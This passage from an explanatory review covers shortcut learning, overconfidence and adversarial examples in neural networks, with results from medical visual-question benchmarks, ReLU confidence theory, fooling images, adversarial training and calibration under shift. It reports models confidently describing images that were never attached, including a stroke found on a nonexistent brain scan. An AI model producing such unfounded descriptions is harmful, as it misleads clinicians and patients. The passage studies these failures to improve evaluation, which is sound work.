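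If a model still answers correctly without the part of the input that should determine the answer, it must be using something else. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six tests of image and video understanding without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The model received no images in training or testing. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models they tried, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

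These results prove that the questions give away many of their answers, but not that a model ignores an X-ray when it has one. Some of the clues, such as a patient's symptoms, are legitimate. Models may also have seen public test questions during training.

*Mirage* also examined stated confidence, which is how sure a model's wording sounds. Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images they had not attached. On average, each model described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked to check a brain scan for signs of a stroke, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large one in the left hemisphere. This description is clearly unfounded even without a label, because there was no scan. Another language model, GPT-5, classified whether each answer expressed doubt, so the rates depend on its classifications. The rates also don't measure the probability the models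 assigned to their answers.

When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried. A developer who asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues suggest discarding every question that any of the compared models can answer correctly without the image. For MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, this left 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This drop makes the model seem to use the images less than it does. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing at random would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter discards many questions that a model answered by luck. The 15.4% accuracy is also below the 20% expected from chance, which suggests that filtering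 raised the proportion of questions whose wording points to a wrong option or whose official answer is wrong.

To avoid questions whose text legitimately hints at the answer, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing would get about 20% right, and with this many questions, luck would typically move that score by only about 3 percentage points.

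To find the clue, they replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, so it had probably been using links between the question and its original set of options. With the image, accuracy rose to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without the image because it often declined to answer. Declining is the right response to a missing image, but it counts as an error in a plain accuracy score. Gu and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, and used the journal's answers as labels.

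They also changed the evidence instead of removing it. For 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that matched an originally wrong option, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, so a shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the image and removed one textual clue at a time. In 306 medical questions, the right option was longer or more specific than the others. Rewriting the options to remove this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on average. In another 101 questions, making wrong options less conspicuous, for example by removing words such as "always" and "never", lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. In a third set, only the right option contained a particular kind of detail, such as a location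 or direction, and removing this difference lowered accuracy by 4.8 points.

Rewriting might have made the questions harder, so Wang and colleagues checked which options models chose afterward. On the 306 questions testing option length, models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 percentage points more often and the unchanged wrong options 2.9 points less often. This is consistent with models having used length as a clue to avoid short options. The pattern could also arise if the language model that rewrote those options made them more plausible. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled rewrites medically valid. The study measured only accuracy.

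Wang and colleagues also compiled 1,000 questions that are hard to answer from the text alone. Accuracy on these was 5.2% without the image and 26.6% with it. Selecting questions that models get wrong also selects faulty ones, and they traced 29 of the 70 errors they examined on the new set to faults in the question or its data.

### Retraining with other random seeds

Developers can also use any of these tests to compare several copies of one model, trained identically except for the random seed. They first confirm that the copies are equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, then run the same test on each, such as measuring accuracy by group or on edited inputs.

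According to D'Amour and colleagues, if all the copies fail in the same way, the best rule for the training data probably has to use the spurious feature. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patients that the photographs don't show, so a model could predict the training labels better by using the ink. But new photographs wouldn't have these marks if the model classified them before a doctor assessed the lesion.

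If the copies differ widely, as the 50 ImageNet networks in the first section did on pixelated images, then each copy has learned one of several possible rules by chance. A better rule may then be available without any loss of ordinary accuracy, but testing on the usual held-out data cannot identify it.

Agreement between copies doesn't show that a model is free of shortcuts. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with digits and vehicles, all four kinds of network used only the digit. The random seed is also only one of the arbitrary choices in training. D'Amour and colleagues mention others, such as the method of setting the starting weights and the schedule of step sizes. Small test sets can make copies look more different than they are. With 200 images and an accuracy of about 60%, the measured accuracies of equally good copies could have a standard deviation of up to 3.5 percentage points.

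The ImageNet comparison measured accuracy and disagreement rather than confidence. The audits in the second section found that many of ImageNet's labels are wrong, but every copy used the same labels, so label errors are unlikely to explain why the copies disagreed.

### Automated searches

Most of these tests start from a feature that someone already suspects is spurious. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose the features. The language model reads training texts without their labels and writes each pattern it finds as a short piece of code that returns true or false. A statistical filter then keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in one part of the training data and again in a second part.

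The main test of UNMASK used two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" often appears in examples labeled as contradictions. To find out whether a classifier uses such a pattern, UNMASK first tests it on the pattern's minority group, the examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label too often there, a language model rewrites some examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning that determines the label. UNMASK then measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

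Ten patterns passed the statistical filter. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One pattern, which combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data, yet neither model used it. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses a pattern, but doesn't show that it does.

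This test measures changes in confidence but doesn't count confident errors. The original labels came from crowd workers, and some were probably wrong. In an audit of 100 rewritten examples, 94 still had the right label. A rewrite often removes several patterns at once, so the measured change may exaggerate the effect of any single one. The search also misses patterns that a short piece of code cannot express, such as a writer's style.

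On film reviews, UNMASK tested 13 patterns and found that BERT used none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise are real evidence that a review is positive. But the result doesn't show that BERT ignored those words. A rewrite that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive has to praise the film in other words, and these could keep the predicted probability of a positive review high.

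Some automated methods report shortcuts where there are none. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods that look for shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its inputs. On artificial data with no shortcut, three methods reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed all the false alarms. But only five methods detected the weakest real shortcut, so this rule would have missed it.

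Many methods for finding spurious features check whether a model's embeddings reveal an attribute such as a patient's sex. A network can represent sex without using it in a diagnosis, so a positive result should be followed by a test that changes the attribute and measures whether the diagnosis changes with it.

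## Inputs far from the training data and inputs built to mislead the model

A classifier that relies only on an animal's shape can still be confidently wrong about a tractor, because it has to choose one of its animal classes. Its confidence depends on how the formula it learned extends beyond the training data. A theorem describes how one very common type of network behaves on inputs far enough from that data.

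### Why confidence can rise with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the theorem for networks that use ReLUs, which include ResNets and many other image networks. A ReLU is the last step in a neuron's computation. It keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero.

For any input, some ReLUs pass on the number they receive and the rest output zero. While this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a weighted sum of the input's values plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. N ReLUs have at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

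Multiplying all the numbers in an input x by a growing factor α moves the input outwards along a straight line from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The input's path therefore can't return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually reach one it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the weights for the class and a_k is its constant. The gap between the top class k and any other class j is

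α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

This gap grows without limit as α grows, so confidence approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical weights in the same region. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights very unlikely in a normally trained network.

For example, suppose that x measures the shape of an animal's back, with x = 1 for the training camel and x = −1 for the training cow, and that the camel logit exceeds the cow logit by 0.5x. At x = 2 the gap is 1, and the confidence in "camel" is 73%. At x = 20 the gap is 10, and the confidence is over 99.99%, although no animal has such a back and the number is probably a typing error. Temperature scaling only raises the x at which the model becomes this confident. With a temperature of 2, the gap reaches 10 at x = 40.

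Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. Each logit is a sum of bumps, one centred on each training example xₗ:

f_k(x) = Σₗ c_kl · exp(−γ ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Here c_kl is the height of the bump for class k, and a larger γ makes the bumps narrower. Far from every training example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. The table compares the two kinds of network for the two animals. The RBF network has γ = 1 and a bump of height 5 for each class, centered on that class's own example.

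| x | Confidence in "camel", ReLU network | Confidence in "camel", RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 99% |
| 2 | 73% | 86% |
| 3 | 82% | 52% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 50% |

Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference in bump heights between two classes. In the example A is 10, so the confidence is at most 55% for any input at least 2.2 away from both animals.

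However, deep RBF networks are hard to train. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried several models of this kind in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and those that resisted misleading inputs made many errors even on their training data.

### Confidence on unrelated images and noise

Pixel values have fixed limits, usually 0 and 1 after scaling, so multiplying a photograph by 20 doesn't give another valid photograph. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. It matters more for measurements without fixed limits. If someone enters an animal's weight in grams instead of kilograms, the value is 1,000 times too large, and a ReLU network whose output still depends on it may become nearly certain of its answer.

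Limiting pixel values doesn't entirely prevent the problem. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by a growing factor until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1. When they clipped the enlarged values to the range from 0 to 1, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. These images are mostly white because multiplying by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values past the upper limit.

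To lower confidence on meaningless inputs, they developed adversarial confidence enhancing training, or ACET. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary labelled images and the other half of noise. Some of the noise is random and some comes from shuffling the pixels of training images, and both kinds get a slight blur. For each noise image, ACET searches for a nearby image on which the network is as confident as possible, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. It then adjusts the network to reduce that confidence. The training loss is

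average cross-entropy on labelled images + λ · average of ln(highest confidence found near each noise image)

and the researchers set λ to 1. The table shows the average confidence of CIFAR-10 networks with and without ACET. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

| Images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
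| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

ACET removed nearly all the unwarranted confidence on noise without raising the error rate, which was 8.9% with ordinary training and 8.4% with ACET. It barely changed the confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects, probably because these look much more like the training images than noise does. But in a network trained on house numbers, ACET lowered the average confidence on images of classrooms from 72% to 15%.

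The search for nearby images was essential. A simpler version that trained on noise without the search also lowered confidence on plain noise to 10.0%, but left it at 98.5% on altered noise. The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET. ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence to 45 for the CIFAR-10 network, but left it at 9.9 for one trained on CIFAR-100.

### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

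Even with ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network was less confident on unfamiliar photographs than on its own test set. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that this is common. The chance that a random unfamiliar image got a lower confidence than a random familiar one (the AUC) ranged from 75% to 99% across datasets and networks.

They attribute the drop to the last step of the network. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, z. Each logit is the length of z times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Training tends to spread the weight vectors evenly, which leaves wide areas of low confidence between the classes. It also makes the network filter out features that don't distinguish the classes. An unfamiliar image usually has few of the remaining features, which makes z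 shorter, or combines them in unusual ways, which makes z point between the classes.

With some simplifying assumptions, Pearce and colleagues summarise this as

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−L · (1/(K − 1) + c)))

where L is the length of z and c is the largest cosine. With ten classes, a familiar image with L = 8 and c = 0.9 gets a confidence of 99.7%. An unfamiliar one with L = 4 and c = 0.5 gets 56%. Multiplying the unfamiliar image's pixel values by ten would make z about ten times as long and bring the confidence close to 100%, as in the theorem.

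Two experiments by Pearce and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, they trained a network to recognise three handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. When they fixed the last layer's weights in uneven arrangements, accuracy on the digits stayed at about 99.5%, but confidence separated digits from clothing much less well. In the second, they gave a digit classifier more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all had digit-like features.

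They also estimated why confidence sometimes stays high on unfamiliar images. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. The average AUC was 88.4%, which is 11.6 points below a perfect score. About 4.2 of those points came from training classes that overlap, or from unfamiliar images whose features differed from those of the training images but still led to high confidence. The other 7.4 came from unfamiliar images whose features looked the same as those of training images, so no rule that uses only the final features can separate them. Networks first trained on ImageNet reached an AUC of 99.5%, but on different datasets, which may have been easier to tell apart.

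A network can have a good AUC and still make many confident errors. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network separated house numbers from its own test photographs with an AUC of 85%, yet its average confidence on the house numbers was 80%. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the test photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Pearce and colleagues state that their results don't cover calibration, and they used datasets whose classes hardly overlap. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes contrary evidence from data with overlapping classes, where the spread of the softmax probabilities was arbitrary on unfamiliar inputs and couldn't identify them.

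Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions tend to drift towards one constant answer. This is usually close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set. With ten equally common classes, confidence falls towards 10%. But if 97% of the training scans are healthy, the constant answer is "healthy" with 97% confidence, so the drift could itself produce confident errors.

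The pattern appeared across eight datasets, three loss functions and several network designs. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar new inputs were by training a simple classifier to tell them from training inputs and recording how easily it could do so. The evidence is weaker for text than for images because their only text dataset consisted of product reviews, and among the unfamiliar reviews they kept only those the network had misclassified, which probably lowered the average confidence.

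To find the cause, they followed inputs through the layers. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlapped little with the directions that the later layers' weights respond to, so their signal shrank from layer to layer. The network's constants, or biases, then determined most of the output. When they set the input's signal to zero near the end of the network, the constants alone gave almost exactly the class shares.

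These findings don't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns different inputs. When an input's numbers grow without limit, its contribution to the logits outgrows the constants, and confidence rises. When pixel values are bounded and the picture lacks the features the network responds to, the constants outweigh the picture's contribution, and confidence usually falls.

The drift is only a tendency. The CIFAR-10 network in the table was more confident on noise than on classrooms, although noise differs more from the training images. Kang and colleagues also found two exceptions. When they added specks of noise to photographs of faces, a network that estimates age moved away from the constant answer and predicted higher ages. They suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In the

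 other exception, images they had altered to mislead a digit classifier produced larger features than ordinary digits did.

### Fooling images

Someone who searches for images that a model classifies with high confidence can find ones that don't follow the usual pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary search, which alters an image at random and keeps the new version if the model's confidence for some class is higher than it was for any earlier image. Altering individual pixels produced images like television static, while altering a formula that draws the whole image produced regular patterns.

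Within 200 rounds, both versions of the search produced images that people couldn't recognise as digits but that a small network trained on handwritten digits classified with a median confidence of 99.99%. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 22% after 20,000 rounds, although the search had found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. With regular patterns, its median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

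Many of these patterns contain something typical of the class. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated parts often lowered the confidence slightly. The network had apparently learned details that distinguish a baseball from the 999 other classes, without needing the overall shape of a ball. A few of the images resemble their class once a viewer knows what to look for, so not all of them are clear errors.

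Nguyen and colleagues think the main reason is that such classifiers learn the probability of each class given an image, but not how likely the image itself is. The region a classifier assigns to "baseball" can therefore be far larger than the part that contains real baseballs, and images deep inside that region get high confidence.

Adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class gave mixed results. On digits, the search for new fooling images still found some with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same kind of formula as the fooling images into the new class, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing method. Averaging the probabilities of three networks didn't stop the search from finding images with at least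 90% confidence for 231 classes.

### Small changes that add up

A fooling image usually doesn't resemble any recognizable object, whereas an adversarial example looks ordinary because it is made by slightly changing a correctly classified image, with the change chosen to produce a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that even a linear model is vulnerable to adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

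Suppose a linear model distinguishes cows from camels using 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. A photograph of a cow scores +2, so the model labels it "cow" with 88% confidence. Subtracting 0.05 from every input with a positive weight and adding 0.05 to every input with a negative weight lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per input, or 5 in total. The new score is −3, so the model labels the altered photograph "camel" with 95% confidence.

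In general, the score moves by

ε · m · n

where ε is the change per input, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, a change of 0.0005 per input would be enough. The direction of each change is what matters. If the signs were random, most of the 1,000 changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.16. Ordinary camera noise is therefore far less likely to have this effect.

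A deep network has no single set of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the slope of the loss with respect to each input instead:

altered image = image + ε · sign(slope of the loss)

They tested this fast gradient sign method on several classifiers. Two of them were maxout networks, which consist of linear pieces like ReLU networks.

| Classifier and images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in wrong answers |
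|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier, digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| RBF network, digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

People could still read the altered digits easily, so the original labels remained correct. The RBF network was wrong more than half the time but had almost no confidence in its errors. (Its confidence can fall below 10% because it scores each digit separately.)

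*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarially altered version did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear explanation of adversarial examples assumes that both images lie in the same region, so it is wrong as an exact account of deep networks. However, the slope at the original image is evidently still accurate enough to find changes that cause errors.

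Adversarial training adds altered images, with their original labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and altered images equal weight in the loss and recomputed the alterations as the network changed. This lowered a maxout network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

ACET, which never trains on altered photographs, also gave some protection. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, it lowered average confidence on adversarial CIFAR-10 images from 100% to 63%. On CIFAR-100, confidence fell only to 86%.

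### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

The linear example shows how small changes can add up, but not why a trained network responds to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the changes exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They call a feature robust if it still predicts the label after the worst possible small change to the image. A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but a small change can make it predict the wrong one.

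To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
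|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always changed to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every altered photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the small alterations that also helps to classify ordinary photographs. With random classes, visible features are of little use, though Ilyas and colleagues cite later work showing that these features could account for a small part of the accuracy.

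A second experiment removed the non-robust features instead, by rebuilding each training image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both normal and adversarial test images. Correct labels therefore don't discourage the use of non-robust features, any more than they discourage the use of spurious ones.

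Shared features would also explain why an image altered to mislead one network often misleads another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images.

Some adversarial examples don't exploit predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples of this kind, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

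People may also notice more of these features than the term "non-robust" suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which of several labels a computer would choose. For most of the images, they guessed the computer's label much more often than chance would predict.

### How robust the best classifiers are

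RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended classifiers using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The newest dated from 2024, so the leading results were the same in 2025 and mid-2026. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset next to the best ordinary classifier. Limits on pixel changes are in steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

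| Dataset | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, changes of at most four steps lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Wrong test labels lower accuracy both with and without an attack, so they are unlikely to explain much of that drop. The true robustness may be lower than these figures, because an attack designed for one model can succeed where AutoAttack fails, so RobustBench invites such attacks. But more robust models may exist that nobody has submitted.

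The robust models also made more errors on unaltered images. Some of the gap in the table comes from differences in design, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary classifiers of the same architecture. On ImageNet, the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. If nobody has a reason to tamper with a system's inputs, adversarial training could therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

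These results measure only accuracy, and a robust model may still assign high confidence to its remaining errors, as the maxout network did. A developer can check for this by applying an attack to the model's test images and counting the high-confidence errors.

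## Testing a model on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

Most of the inputs a model receives in use are ordinary photographs, scans and questions that differ somewhat from the training data, rather than noise or attacks. Three kinds of difference need separate tests. The mix of inputs may change, so that rare cases become common. A known class may appear in an unfamiliar form, such as a breed of cow that the training set lacked. Or an input may belong to no known class, such as a horse shown to a classifier for cows and camels.

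### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a model is right about 98% of common cases and 40% of rare ones. If a share r of the inputs are rare, its accuracy is

(1 − r) · 98% + r · 40%

Suppose also that its average confidence is 98% on common cases and 90% on rare ones.

| Share of rare cases | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 98% | 2.5 points |
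| 20% | 86% | 96% | 10 points |
| 50% | 69% | 94% | 25 points |

No label has changed, and the model gives every input the same answer as before. A developer can predict this effect from existing held-out data by measuring accuracy in each group and weighting the results by the new mix. The prediction assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, and its precision is limited by how well the rare group's accuracy is known. If 1,000 held-out examples include 50 rare ones and the model gets 20 of those right, its true accuracy on rare cases could plausibly be from 27% to 54%. With equal numbers of common and rare cases, its overall accuracy could then be from about 62% to 76%.

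Classes can also become more or less common, which changes the right probability for a given input. Suppose half of the training scans showed a disease, and a calibrated model gives a new scan a 90% chance of showing it, or odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, the odds before any scan are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. If the disease looks the same in the clinic as in the training data, the right odds for this scan are 9 to 19, a probability of 32%, but an unadjusted model still gives 90%.

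### Known classes in unfamiliar forms

Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained ResNet-18 networks on some kinds of examples from each class and tested them on the other kinds. The correct answer was always one of the classes the networks had learned.

| Task | Unfamiliar examples | Error rate, familiar | Error rate, unfamiliar | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar |
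|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from faces | People under 18 or over 59 | 2.8% | 14.7% | 1.3% | 10.9% |
| Cat or dog | Eight new breeds | 1.6% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| Mammal, bird, fish or herptile (reptile or amphibian) | New kinds of animal | 10.4% | 29.1% | 4.8% | 18.7% |

When the face network was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong about people outside the training ages as about people within them. In a fourth task, the unfamiliar photographs came from the same website as the training photographs, but different people had collected them at a different time. The calibration error in that task rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

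Li and Hoiem's explanation is that the training loss barely constrains a model's predictions where training inputs are rare. Each kind of input counts towards the average loss in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose one breed makes up one in 10,000 training pictures. Lowering the probability of the right class for that breed from 50% to 1% raises the average loss by

(ln 100 − ln 2) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0004

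The loss doesn't change for a breed that is missing altogether, like the cow on a beach in the first section. Li and Hoiem didn't test this explanation directly, but they cite evidence that networks are more stable near their training data.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, provide some support for it. They trained networks to sort ImageNet pictures into 25 broad categories, using 383 subtypes for training and another 3,872 for testing. A ResNet-50's accuracy was 91% on new pictures of the training subtypes and 61% on the unseen subtypes, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Overconfidence was generally worst in categories with few training subtypes. For dogs, which had 117, confidence stayed close to accuracy. When they spread the same number of training images per category over four subtypes instead of one, the increase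 in calibration error on unseen subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23.

Unseen subtypes are also harder to detect from a model's confidence than corrupted images are. Su and colleagues blurred and otherwise corrupted familiar images until accuracy fell by as much as it had on unseen subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. A developer who tests only with corrupted images may therefore expect too large a drop in confidence on a new breed or species.

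Scores meant to detect novelty helped little. On the three ImageNet-based tasks, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar inputs caught only 12% to 16% of the unseen subtypes. These networks were trained from scratch. When training started instead from a network already trained on ImageNet, calibration error rose by 13 points rather than 19. The effect was also smaller on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, where networks trained on 3,427 species lost 7 to 13 points of accuracy on new species.

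### Inputs that belong to no known class

A classifier whose only classes are cow and camel can't label a horse correctly. Softmax makes the two probabilities add up to 100%, so one class must get at least 50%. If 3% of the inputs show other animals, accuracy can't exceed 97%, however well the model has learned its two classes.

Any answer from a model trained to label only cows and camels is wrong when the photograph shows a horse, so a useful test counts how many of these answers exceed the confidence threshold. Suppose a threshold of 90% accepts the model's answers for 95% of cows and camels but also for 40% of horses. If 300 of 10,000 photographs show horses, the model makes 120 confident errors about horses alone. A higher threshold would reduce that number, but the system would abstain on more cows and camels.

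A model's confidence usually falls on pictures unlike its training data, but the fall may be too small to prevent confident errors. For inputs with extremely large values, confidence can approach 100%. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of letters. They compared ordinary networks with several methods designed to represent uncertainty better, and most of these still gave highly confident answers.

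They also trained a text classifier on posts from ten internet discussion groups. Most methods were least certain about sentences from an unrelated collection, and more certain about posts from ten other discussion groups. Unknown classes that resemble the known ones therefore make a harder test. For example, testing the cow-and-camel classifier on horses will probably reveal more about it than testing it on tractors.

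### Whether shift makes calibration worse

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to the photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As the distortions grew stronger, both accuracy and calibration got worse with every method they tested. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and under mild distortion, but its calibration error rose considerably under stronger distortion. In another test, they replaced some of the inputs to a model that predicts advertising clicks with random values. Temperature scaling then gave a worse Brier score, the average squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, than no correction.

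Two years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, which are small filters that a network applies across the whole image. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested whether the trend had continued in *Beyond Overconfidence* by comparing three older architectures (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA).

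On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer models were more accurate but less well calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the Vision Transformer. Wrong test labels are unlikely to explain the underconfidence, since they usually lower measured accuracy, which makes a model look overconfident.

Hekler and colleagues then used 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five came from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, at five severities each. The other two contained real photographs. One was newly collected using ImageNet's original procedure, and the other contained pictures its makers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

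Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six architectures. The older models became more overconfident, while the newer ones moved from underconfidence towards calibration or slight overconfidence. As a result, the newer models' calibration error often fell even as they made more mistakes. On the new collection, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift.

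Temperature scaling worked very well on familiar pictures, cutting ConvNeXt's calibration error from 9.4% to 1.6%. But under severe corruption, it raised EVA's calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth severity level and 3.4 at the fifth. It also worsened EVA's calibration on the new collection of ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt still benefited on that collection, but not on the deliberately difficult pictures.

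Correcting a model's confidence on familiar inputs can make it overconfident on shifted ones. Suppose an underconfident model loses 20 points of accuracy under shift but only 10 points of confidence. A temperature below 1 makes its confidence match its accuracy on familiar inputs, but also raises its confidence on shifted inputs, where it can then exceed accuracy.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Confidence before correction | Confidence after correction |
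|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 86% | 77% | 86% |
| Shifted | 66% | 67% | 76% |

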